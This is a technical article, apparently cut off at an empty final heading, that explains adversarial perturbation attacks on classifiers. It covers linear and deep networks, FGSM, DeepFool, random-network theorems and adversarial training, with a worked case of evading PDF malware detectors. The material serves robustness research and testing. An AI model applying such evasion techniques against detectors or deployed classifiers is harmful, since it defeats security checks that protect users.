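# Extending adversarial perturbation attacks from linear classifiers to deep neural networks

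## The attack on a linear classifier, and what changes in a deep network

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to a machine-learning model's input to change the model's prediction. In the usual example, the attacker shifts the pixel values of a photograph by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and an image classifier then puts the photograph in the wrong class. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as an evasion attack because it happens after training and changes only the input. In 2004, two groups of researchers showed that spammers could evade the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, two other groups independently used gradients to find adversarial examples for linear models and neural networks.

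A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters. Few real attackers know that much, but white-box attacks are still worth studying, mainly because they test a system against the worst case, as NIST points out. Someone measuring the robustness of their own model already has this knowledge.

The input x is a list of n numbers with correct class y, and we assume the model classifies it correctly. The attacker adds a small perturbation δ to x. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model predicts any class other than y for x + δ. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model predicts a class t that the attacker chose beforehand. A norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is its Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*,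 includes the norm in the definition of an adversarial example but acknowledges that neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ perfectly models human perception.

The attacker can pose the problem in two ways, and for a linear classifier one calculation solves both. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the prediction. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at x as the ℓ2 size of that δ. A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum size ε and looks for a perturbation no larger than ε that causes a wrong prediction.

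### Two classes

An affine classifier, which ordinary usage calls linear, computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With two classes it needs only one score,

f(x) = w·x + b,

and the sign of the score decides the prediction. The decision boundary is the set where f(x) = 0. This set is a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the weight vector w stands perpendicular to it.

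Adding δ to the input changes the score by exactly w·δ, wherever x lies. To reach the boundary the attacker therefore needs w·δ = −f(x). Now split δ into a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part leaves the score where it was and only makes δ longer, so the shortest solution has none of it. That leaves δ = cw for some number c, and substituting gives c‖w‖₂² = −f(x). The answer is

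r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²,

with length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. Geometrically, r carries x to its orthogonal projection on the hyperplane. The end point is a tie between the classes, so an attacker who wants an actual change of prediction takes a slightly longer step in the same direction.

Other norms need one more tool, Hölder's inequality. For exponents p and q with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p.

The exponent q is the dual of p: 2 is its own dual, and 1 and ∞ are dual to each other. Since the attacker needs |w·δ| = |f(x)|, every successful perturbation has ‖δ‖_p ≥ |f(x)|/‖w‖_q. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove by this route that |f(x)|/‖w‖_q is the exact distance to the boundary. What remains is to exhibit a perturbation that attains the bound, and this one does:

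δᵢ = −f(x) sign(wᵢ) |wᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^q.

For p = 2, the general formula reduces to the projection above. For p = ∞, the exponent q − 1 is zero, so every coordinate with a nonzero weight moves by the same amount, |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, and only the signs differ. In the limit p → 1, the whole change goes into the coordinate with the largest weight. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) takes the formula from a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis, so the formula is older than the study of adversarial examples in deep networks.

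*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) derives the same distance from the definition of the dual norm, which explains why a different norm appears in the denominator. The dual norm of w is the largest value of w·v over all vectors v of size 1, so it is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score. The distance to the boundary is then the score the attacker has to remove, divided by the fastest rate at which a perturbation can remove it.

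For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary | Perturbation | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 20/5 = 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (−2.86, −2.86) | (0.14, 1.14) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 20/4 = 5 | (0, −5) | (3, −1) |

All three new inputs satisfy 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, so they lie on the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the distance as the radius at which a growing ball around x first touches the hyperplane. The ℓ2 ball is a disc and touches the hyperplane at (0.6, 0.8). The ℓ∞ ball is a square and touches it at a corner. The ℓ1 ball is a square rotated by 45 degrees and touches it at its lowest vertex.

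For a fixed linear classifier, Risse and colleagues prove that changing the norm multiplies every input's distance to the decision boundary by the same constant, here 7/5 from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, so the most fragile inputs stay the most fragile. But changing the norm can change which of two classifiers is more robust at a given input. The classifier 5x₁ + 5 also gives x = (3, 4) a score of 20, and its distance is 4 in all three norms. At this input, it is as robust as the first classifier in ℓ2, more robust in ℓ∞ and less robust in ℓ1.

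The fixed-budget version uses the same direction with a different length. With a budget of ε, the lowest score the attack can reach is f(x) − ε‖w‖_q. In the example, an ℓ∞ budget of 2 lowers the score only to 6, so no attack can succeed. A budget of 3 lowers it to −1, which is enough for the attack to succeed. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) derives the corresponding condition for a linearised network, showing that the linearised problem has no solution when ε times the dual norm of the gradient is smaller than the margin.

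Linear classifiers are easier to attack when the input has many dimensions. Zhao points out that an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, a sum over all coordinates, so many negligible changes can add up to a large one. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, a common size for these models, has 150,528 input values. If every weight had size 0.01, changing each value by one step on the 8-bit colour scale (1/255) could move the score by about 5.9.

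### Several classes

With more than two classes the classifier computes one score per class, f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k, and predicts the class with the highest. The useful quantity is the class margin against a rival class k,

m_k(x) = f_y(x) − f_k(x) = (w_y − w_k)·x + (b_y − b_k).

The prediction is wrong once the margin over at least one rival class is negative. Each margin is an affine function of x, so each rival class defines a hyperplane and a two-class problem of the kind already solved.

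The region in which class y wins is the set where every margin is at least zero. It is an intersection of half-spaces, which makes it a convex polyhedron with flat faces. To leave it, the input has to cross only one face. The attacker can therefore compute the distance to each rival's hyperplane and keep the smallest. As Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put it, the answer is the projection of x onto the nearest face. If j is the rival that minimises m_k(x)/‖w_k − w_y‖₂, then

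r = m_j(x) (w_j − w_y) / ‖w_j − w_y‖₂².

For another norm, the dual norm replaces ‖·‖₂ in the choice of j, and the step takes the form given for two classes.

The class with the nearest decision boundary need not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, x is still (3, 4) and class y has the same score as before, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, while class A always scores 0 and class B scores 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 9. The scores at x are 20 for y, 8 for B and 0 for A. The margin between y and B is only 12, but their weights differ by (0, −2), so the margin shrinks slowly as x moves and the distance to the boundary is 12/2 = 6. The margin between y and A is 20, but their weights differ by (−3, −4), which has length 5, so the distance is 20/5 = 4 and the smallest perturbation changes the class to A.

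In this setting, a failed attack proves that the prediction is safe within the budget ε. If every margin m_k(x) exceeds ε‖w_y − w_k‖_q, no perturbation of size ε can close any margin, so the prediction cannot change. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) states this proof, called a certificate, for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The smallest ratio m_k(x)/‖w_y − w_k‖_q is the size of the smallest attack that can succeed.

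Targeted attacks are harder, even on a linear classifier, because the target class t has to beat every other class. The attacker must reach a particular polyhedron instead of just leaving one. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, writes the ℓ2 version as a quadratic program, which minimises a squared length under one linear constraint per competing class. Sridhar also gives a shortcut that uses only the constraint against the correct class. Applied to the example with B as the target, the shortcut gives δ = (0, −6) and the new input (3, −2), where y and B tie at −4 but A wins with 0. The true solution is δ = (4/3, −6), of length about 6.15, and it ends at a corner where all three classes tie. For the full problem, Sridhar suggests solving all the constraints as equalities with a matrix pseudoinverse. This gives the true solution in the example, but in general it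 forces ties that the attacker does not need and makes the perturbation longer than necessary.

### The deep network

A deep network replaces the single weighted sum with a stack of layers. A network with two hidden layers computes

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), f(x) = W₃h₂ + b₃.

Each W is a matrix of weights and each b a vector of constants. The function ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without it the three layers would collapse into one affine function. The last layer outputs one class score per class, and the field calls these scores logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities,

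p_k = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

without changing their order, so the highest logit still decides the prediction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for classifiers is usually the cross-entropy −log p_y. In terms of the class margins it equals log(1 + Σ exp(−m_k)), with the sum running over the rivals. The loss is near zero when every margin is large and grows roughly in proportion once some margin turns strongly negative.

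An attacker needs to know how the scores respond to the input, and the input gradient supplies that. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. In training the derivatives of interest are those with respect to the weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and carries the computation one step further, to x. For a class margin in the network above the result is

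∇m_k(x) = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ (v_y − v_k),

where v_k is the row of W₃ that belongs to class k, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every ReLU unit that is on at x and a 0 for every unit that is off. One forward and one backward pass produce it.

This gradient replaces the weight difference w_y − w_k in the linear formulas, so the estimated distance to rival k becomes m_k(x)/‖∇m_k(x)‖_q. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) writes the boundary between two classes in the same way, using the rows of the network's local Jacobian, the matrix of the gradients of all the class scores. The fast gradient sign method applies the ℓ∞ step to the loss, and DeepFool repeats the projection at each new point.

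### What breaks

For a ReLU network, the linear formula is exact if the perturbed input stays in the activation region where the attacker computed the gradient. An activation region is the set of inputs that share one on/off pattern of units, and almost every input lies inside one. Within a region, D₁ and D₂ do not change, so the network is an affine function of its input.

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, tested whether a perturbation that changes the class in the local affine function also changes it in the network. The test covered three pretrained image networks, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, with 18 combinations of image, source class and target class for each. For every combination, Armenta computed the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that raises the target's score 0.1 above the source's in the local affine function while keeping pixel values in their legal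 range. In all 54 cases the perturbed image left its activation region, and the network's actual scores did not flip. This is a demanding test of the linear formula, because the ℓ1 solution pushes a few pixel values to their limits, while an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ solution would spread much smaller changes over the whole image. Armenta also did not keep the records of the individual runs. Still, the results show that an affine function that is exact near x does not guarantee a successful attack when the step needed to change the class is long.

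The class regions also change shape. Within each activation region, the set of inputs assigned to class y is still a polyhedron, but these pieces join at angles, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the class region as a whole is no longer a polyhedron. The distance to its boundary therefore can't be found by comparing a short list of faces. Risse and colleagues say that computing the exact distance for complex models takes a great deal of computation, if it is tractable at all, and they use strong attacks instead. A successful attack still proves that the distance is at most the length of its perturbation, but a failed one no longer certifies anything by itself.

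The gradient, moreover, depends on where the attacker takes it. A network with one input and two hidden units shows the effect. Let its score be

s(x) = max(0, x + 5) − 3 max(0, x − 1) − 4,

with the prediction changing where s(x) = 0, at x = −1 and at x = 2. At x = 0.9 the score is 1.9 and the slope is 1. The linear formula sends the attacker left, to −1, over a distance of 1.9. That attack works, but the nearest boundary lies on the other side, at a distance of 1.1. From x = 1.1, where the second unit is on, the slope is −2 and the same formula finds the boundary at 2 exactly. An attacker who trusted the gradient at 0.9 would report the network as considerably more robust than it is.

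The loss poses a problem even in a linear classifier. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) considers the worst loss that a perturbation of bounded size can cause when the last layer is linear. This worst loss has a closed form for the multi-class hinge loss, which depends only on the smallest margin. For softmax cross-entropy, the derivation gives only an upper bound, because it allows a different worst perturbation for each class, while a real attack must use the same perturbation for all classes.

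The gradient of cross-entropy also mixes the classes. It equals −Σ p_k ∇m_k(x), a sum that weights each rival class by its probability. In the three-class example, B has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ and A has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The gradient therefore points almost exactly towards B, although A is nearer, and an attacker who follows it needs a step of length 5 when a step of length 4 in another direction would be enough. The gradient's length is only about 0.000012, because the classifier is confident and all the rivals' probabilities are tiny. Multiplying every weight and constant by ten shrinks this gradient by more than forty orders of magnitude without changing any prediction or distance.

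## How far a single linear step works on a deep network

Until 2013, published methods for evading a trained classifier covered only linear classifiers and classifiers with one convex class region. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) extended the attack to any classifier whose score has a gradient. In the paper's setting, a malicious file has a positive score, which the attacker wants to lower. The attack computes the gradient at the current point, takes a small step against it, projects the result back if the total change exceeds the budget, and repeats.

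One test of this attack used detectors that flag malicious PDF files by counting about 100 keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, and the ℓ1 norm measured the change. One target was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard kind of affine classifier. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight until its count reached a cap, then moved to the next keyword. This is the ℓ1 solution from the linear case. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past the detector. SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which score a file by its distances to training examples, were somewhat harder to evade.

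Small neural networks with one hidden layer looked much more robust, mostly because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary. With so little gradient to follow, the descent stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless files, the attack crossed the boundary far more often.

### The linearity argument

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Researchers who found such examples in deep networks had at first suspected extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting.

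The argument starts from the ℓ∞ attack on an affine score, which changes the score by ε‖w‖₁. For n inputs with an average weight magnitude of m, the change is εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

If each input moves by +ε or −ε at random, instead of with signs the attacker chooses, most of the terms cancel and the change in the score has a standard deviation of only ε‖w‖₂. With weights of equal size m, this is εm√n. The chosen perturbation changes the score by √n times this amount, or about 388 times for an image with 150,528 input values. A classifier can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail under a chosen perturbation that changes each pixel by the same amount as the noise does.

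Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks by pointing to how engineers design them. ReLU units are linear on each side of zero, which makes networks easier to train. Even networks with S-shaped activation functions operate mostly on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve, because designers tune them to do so.

### The fast gradient sign method

If the network is nearly linear around x, the attacker can replace the training loss J with its linearisation, J(x) + ∇J(x)·δ, and apply the exact ℓ∞ solution to it:

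δ = ε sign(∇J(x)).

Goodfellow and colleagues named this step the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient computation and raises the linearised loss by ε‖∇J(x)‖₁, the largest increase possible within the perturbation budget.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a two-class affine classifier trained with cross-entropy. The loss rises whenever the score of the correct class falls, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to separate handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the perturbed ones. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large change, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits.

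On all ten digits, with the same budget, FGSM produced an error rate of 99.9% for a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several affine functions. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, FGSM produced an error rate of 87.15% for a convolutional maxout network, with ε = 0.1 on preprocessed pixels whose standard deviation was about 0.5. So one linear step was enough for most images. For the remaining tenth or so, the failure of FGSM alone doesn't show whether the image had no adversarial example within the budget or the step went in the wrong direction.

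Goodfellow and colleagues also varied ε for one image and plotted the ten class scores along the FGSM direction. The scores formed visibly straight segments, and the wrong class had the highest score over a wide range of ε. When the maxout network and the shallow softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which is much less linear, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. These results fit the view that the deep network had learned a nearly linear classifier, at least in the directions that matter for the attack.

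### The error of one step

How far the step can be trusted depends on how fast the gradient changes. Let m be the class margin, and suppose its gradient is L-Lipschitz, which means that moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most Lr. Along the straight path from x to x + δ, the gradient at a fraction t of the way differs from the starting gradient by at most Lt‖δ‖₂. Adding up the resulting errors along the path gives

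|m(x + δ) − m(x) − ∇m(x)·δ| ≤ ½L‖δ‖₂².

For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the linear prediction is therefore wrong by at most ½Lε². After a step of length ε against the gradient, the margin is at most m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₂ + ½Lε².

Suppose the margin is 2 and its gradient has length 4, so the linear formula puts the boundary at a distance of 0.5. If L = 1, a step of 0.54 is certain to reach the boundary, and no perturbation shorter than 0.47 can. If L = 10, no step length is guaranteed to succeed, and the bound rules out only perturbations shorter than 0.35. In general, the guarantee exists when ‖∇m(x)‖₂² is at least 2L·m(x), so a steep gradient and a small margin favour the single step.

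Curvature matters more under an ℓ∞ budget than the small change to each pixel suggests. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 8/255 is a step of Euclidean length about 12. The error bound grows with the square of that length, while the predicted fall in the margin grows only linearly.

This bound is no use for a ReLU network, because the gradient is constant inside each activation region but jumps at the boundary, so no finite L covers both sides. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri et al., 2021) uses an inequality that allows jumps. Suppose the attacker picks the step from x that would change a score f by η if f were affine. The actual change then differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change of the gradient from its value at x within the step's length. If the attacker aims for η = −2f(x),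 the score is sure to change sign as long as the gradient changes by less than half its original length everywhere within that distance.

The remaining task is to show that the gradient changes little although some units switch on or off. Bubeck and colleagues do this for a network with k hidden ReLU units,

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x),

where each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random and each wᵢ is a random Gaussian vector of length about 1. The input has d values and length √d. A perturbation δ can switch unit i only if |wᵢ·δ| is at least |wᵢ·x|. The second number is typically about 1, while the first is about ‖δ‖₂/√d, so few units switch. For a fixed δ of length R, the probability that a given unit switches is at most R√(2 log d/d) + 1/d, which is about 4.3% for R = 1 and d = 10,000. The switched units have random signs aᵢ, so their effects on the gradient largely cancel.

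The attacker chooses δ after seeing the weights, so a bound for a fixed δ isn't enough. Bubeck and colleagues therefore lay a fine grid over all perturbations of the allowed length and prove the bound for every grid point at once. At most 4d units can switch between a grid point and the perturbations immediately around it, which has little effect if k is much larger than d.

### Networks with random weights

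Random weights also explain why the boundary is so close. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the score is the dot product of the gradient and the input, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂, is therefore ‖x‖₂ times the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and the input. With random weights, the gradient points in a random direction, so in d dimensions it is almost perpendicular to the input, with an absolute cosine of about 1/√d. The boundary should then lie about ‖x‖₂/√d from the input. For an image with 150,528 values, that is roughly 0.26% of the image's L2 norm.

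A series of theorems turns this estimate into a proof that the attack succeeds. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, used gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as its steps shrink to zero. They showed that the gradient keeps at least a minimum length throughout a ball around x. Within that ball, only a few of the clearly active units in each layer can switch off, and the weights of the remaining units still pass enough of the signal through. Gradient flow therefore lowers the score at a guaranteed minimum rate until its sign flips. The gradient's direction may change along the way, so this proof alone doesn't justify a single step.

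Bubeck and colleagues justified the single step for networks with one hidden layer. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks by splitting the change in the gradient into one term per layer. Each term contains the units that switch in that layer, multiplied by the weights before and after it. The narrowest earlier layer matters because it limits how many independent directions a ball of inputs can still fill when it reaches the layer in question. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width but proved near-linearity only along the gradient. The gradient at x depends on the first-layer weights' response to x, so the part of the weight matrix perpendicular to x is still random, and their proof averages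 over it.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the analysis to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Because the weights are shared, a convolutional layer has far less randomness than a fully connected one. The paper uses a Fourier decomposition to split each convolution into many small independent blocks, then applies standard results on random matrices to limit how much any block can amplify its input. It uses this limit to show that the score is at most a constant, and that the gradient has at least a constant length and changes by no more than a third of that length nearby.

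| Result | Network | Condition on width | Search | Perturbation relative to ‖x‖₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer far narrower than the one before | Gradient flow | About 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU or smooth | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU also at least about d log² d | One step | About 1/√d |
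| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step | About 1/√d, with a factor that grows exponentially with depth |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any continuous activation | Any width that grows without limit | One step | 1/√d times a factor that may grow as slowly as one likes |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation (not ReLU), fixed depth | Little or no growth from layer to layer | One step | About 1/√d if most input values are not close to zero |

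The first four results hold with a probability that either approaches 1 or can be chosen in advance, and the convolutional result holds with a probability of at least 95%. Depth must be limited, because Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a suitable power of d computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

These theorems are asymptotic, and their constants can be enormous. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the width of the narrowest layer exceeds (log w)^(240ℓ), where w is the width of the widest layer and ℓ is the number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer, equal widths and all other constants set to 1, that condition fails for every width from 3 units up to about 10⁷⁸⁰. Simulations are better evidence for networks of ordinary size. Bubeck and colleagues drew random networks with one hidden layer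 and found that a gradient step flipped the sign of the output for all 10,000 sampled inputs once d and k were both above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but needed larger values of d and k.

### Trained networks

The theorems show that the sign of the output is unstable in a network with random weights, which has not learned a task. They don't show that a good classifier makes mistakes. Training also breaks the assumption behind the distance estimate, because it moves the scores of real images away from zero, and the gradient is then no longer guaranteed to be almost perpendicular to the image. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that certain trained networks with one hidden layer are vulnerable, but it applies only when there are at most about √d training examples, where d is the input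 dimension. For MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, the limit would be about 28 training images, and the training set has 60,000.

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to separate even from odd MNIST digits, with every image scaled to length 28. They then used gradient descent to search for adversarial examples starting from 1,000 images. For most images they found one within a distance of a few units, compared with an estimate of 1 for random weights. The estimate's order of magnitude therefore still holds after training in this easy case, although the search took many steps.

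In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to estimate the distance from images to the decision boundary during training. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, the boundary was very close to the images before training, moved away during the first pass through the data, and then gradually moved closer as accuracy improved. It was never again as far away as it was after the first pass. Trained networks are therefore vulnerable too, but the random starting point doesn't explain why, since the first pass had largely undone its effect.

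*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity argument on trained networks by computing where the line from an image to its FGSM example crosses from one linear region of the network to another. The two ends lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction crossed more regions than random directions did. These results refute a strict version of the linear explanation, in which the image and its adversarial example share one affine function, and Armenta's experiments point the same way. The paper concludes that its results refute the linear explanation as a whole, but counting crossings doesn't measure how much the gradient changes. A network can stay close to linear across many regions if each crossing changes the gradient only slightly, as happens in the random networks.

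Curvature of the boundary does measure that kind of change, and it can spoil the linear solution in two ways. If the margin bends along the gradient, the step is too short or too long. If the boundary bends sideways, the nearest boundary point may not lie on the gradient line. When the line meets the boundary at a right angle at distance r from x, that point is the nearest one in its neighbourhood unless the boundary curves around x more tightly than a circle of radius r. A very close boundary can therefore be strongly curved without misleading the attacker. Mickisch and colleagues cite measurements by Fawzi and colleagues, who found that boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions and curved in only a few. This favours the linear step, but the direction an attacker picks may not be one of the flat ones, and the extra region crossings along the FGSM direction suggest that it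 is not typical.

### Training against a single step

A single step works much less well on a network trained to resist it. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data and recomputes them as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss at the FGSM example, and its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained with random noise of the same size, +ε or −ε, still had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM.

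One of their results suggests that the improvement was smaller than it appeared. FGSM examples computed from the original, undefended network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the defended one, slightly more than examples computed from the defended network's own gradient. If the defended network had been close to linear, its own gradient should have produced more errors. According to Bubeck and colleagues, Madry and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks trained this way are still fooled by attacks that take several gradient steps, and that training against such attacks gives better protection.

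Researchers call the severe form of this failure catastrophic overfitting: a network trained against single steps learns to resist them and loses its resistance to several. Single-step training checks the loss at the original image and at one other point, the far end of the FGSM step. The network can lower the loss there by becoming robust, or by bending its scores so that the end of the step is safe and the danger lies somewhere else. A margin that depends on one input t shows the second possibility:

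m(t) = 1 − 4t + 8 max(0, t − 0.5).

The image sits at t = 0, where the margin is 1, and the budget is 1. The slope at 0 is −4, so FGSM moves to t = 1, where the margin is 1 again and the prediction is correct. At t = 0.5 the margin is −1, so two steps of 0.5 would find the error after the first step. The linear minimum-norm formula would also find it, because it correctly puts the boundary at t = 1/4. With an affine margin, FGSM could not pass over an error and end at a correct prediction, because the margin would keep falling along the whole step.

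Someone using FGSM to test a network should therefore at least try several step lengths up to ε. This finds errors that lie along the gradient line, as in the example, but doesn't help when the gradient points in a poor direction. Projected gradient attacks recompute the direction after every step, so they search more of the perturbations that ε allows.

### Curvature of the activation function

Designers can control curvature through the activation function. In a network with one hidden layer of smooth units, the matrix of second derivatives of the score is a weighted sum of the activation function's second derivatives, so a smaller second derivative gives a tighter bound on the error of a linear step. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) tested how the largest second derivative, max|σ″|, affects adversarially trained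 networks. They used three families of smooth activation functions, each with a parameter α that sharpens the bend at zero as it increases. The simplest is (1/α) ln(1 + exp(αx)), a rounded ReLU whose largest second derivative is α/4. In the other two families, the maximum is α/2 and α.

Yu and colleagues trained two network architectures on CIFAR-10 and one of them on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version, using three methods of adversarial training. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, so a defence that stopped only single-step attacks would have scored badly. Robust accuracy rose with max|σ″| up to about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then fell. For the smaller architecture on CIFAR-10, the three families gave nearly the same curve when max|σ″| was below 15.

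| Activation function | max\|σ″\| | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Mish | 0.362 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Best tuned family | 7.0 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The gain of about three percentage points over ReLU and GELU is based on one training run per setting, though all three tuned families score above 54%. Among the standard functions, max|σ″| is a poor predictor of robust accuracy. ELU and GELU have similar values, but their robust accuracies differ by more than eight points.

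Yu and colleagues base their explanation on the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights. In networks without adversarial training, they found these were smallest when max|σ″| was between 4 and 10. A linear attack changes only the input, and it is limited by the curvature of the scores around an image. The measurement doesn't show whether that curvature also falls.

They also argue that too small a second derivative limits which functions the network can represent. This is doubtful because, within each family, changing α only rescales the activation function. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α makes a unit with parameter 1 equivalent to one with parameter α. Networks with different values of α can therefore represent the same functions, with the same curvature in the input, so the differences in robust accuracy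 must come from which of those functions training finds.

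## Choosing the rival class and the margin to attack

To run a gradient attack, the attacker has to choose a function of the class scores and follow its gradient. The function must change gradually with the input. A function that equals 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right doesn't work, because it is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it jumps.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, require such a substitute objective to be zero or negative exactly when the classifier predicts the attack's target class. An objective is faithful in this sense if it crosses a known threshold exactly when the prediction changes. For an untargeted attack, the smallest class margin over all rivals is faithful, because it is negative exactly when some rival outscores the correct class.

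Suppose the attacker finds the rival class and the perturbation within the budget that together make the margin as small as possible. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) prove in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that if this perturbation doesn't cause an error, no perturbation within the budget does. The proof holds for any classifier, but it requires the global minimum, and gradient descent on a deep network may stop at a local one.

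Cross-entropy, −log p_y, isn't faithful when there are more than two classes. A loss below log 2 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. With K classes, a loss above log K means that the correct class has less than 1/K, so some rival has more and the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. This range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 to 6.91 for a thousand.

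An example in Robey (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, shows how this can mislead an attacker. It compares two possible outputs of one classifier, using a small probability offset ε that has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. With ten classes and ε = 0.01, they are:

| Output | Correct class | First rival | Each other rival | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
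| A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | Right | 2.21 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | Wrong | 0.71 |

An attacker who could reach both outputs and wanted the highest cross-entropy would choose A, which is still classified correctly. With the margin as the objective, the attacker would choose B, which is misclassified. Robey and colleagues trace the problem to the loss's origin in training. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the 0-or-1 error, so a defender who lowers it also limits the error. But raising an upper bound, as the attacker does, doesn't guarantee that the error rises.

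The example doesn't show how often a real network can produce both outputs within one budget. An attack can also check the prediction after every step and stop at the first error, so a badly placed maximum makes it fail only if no step on the way there causes an error.

### The leading rival and the nearest rival

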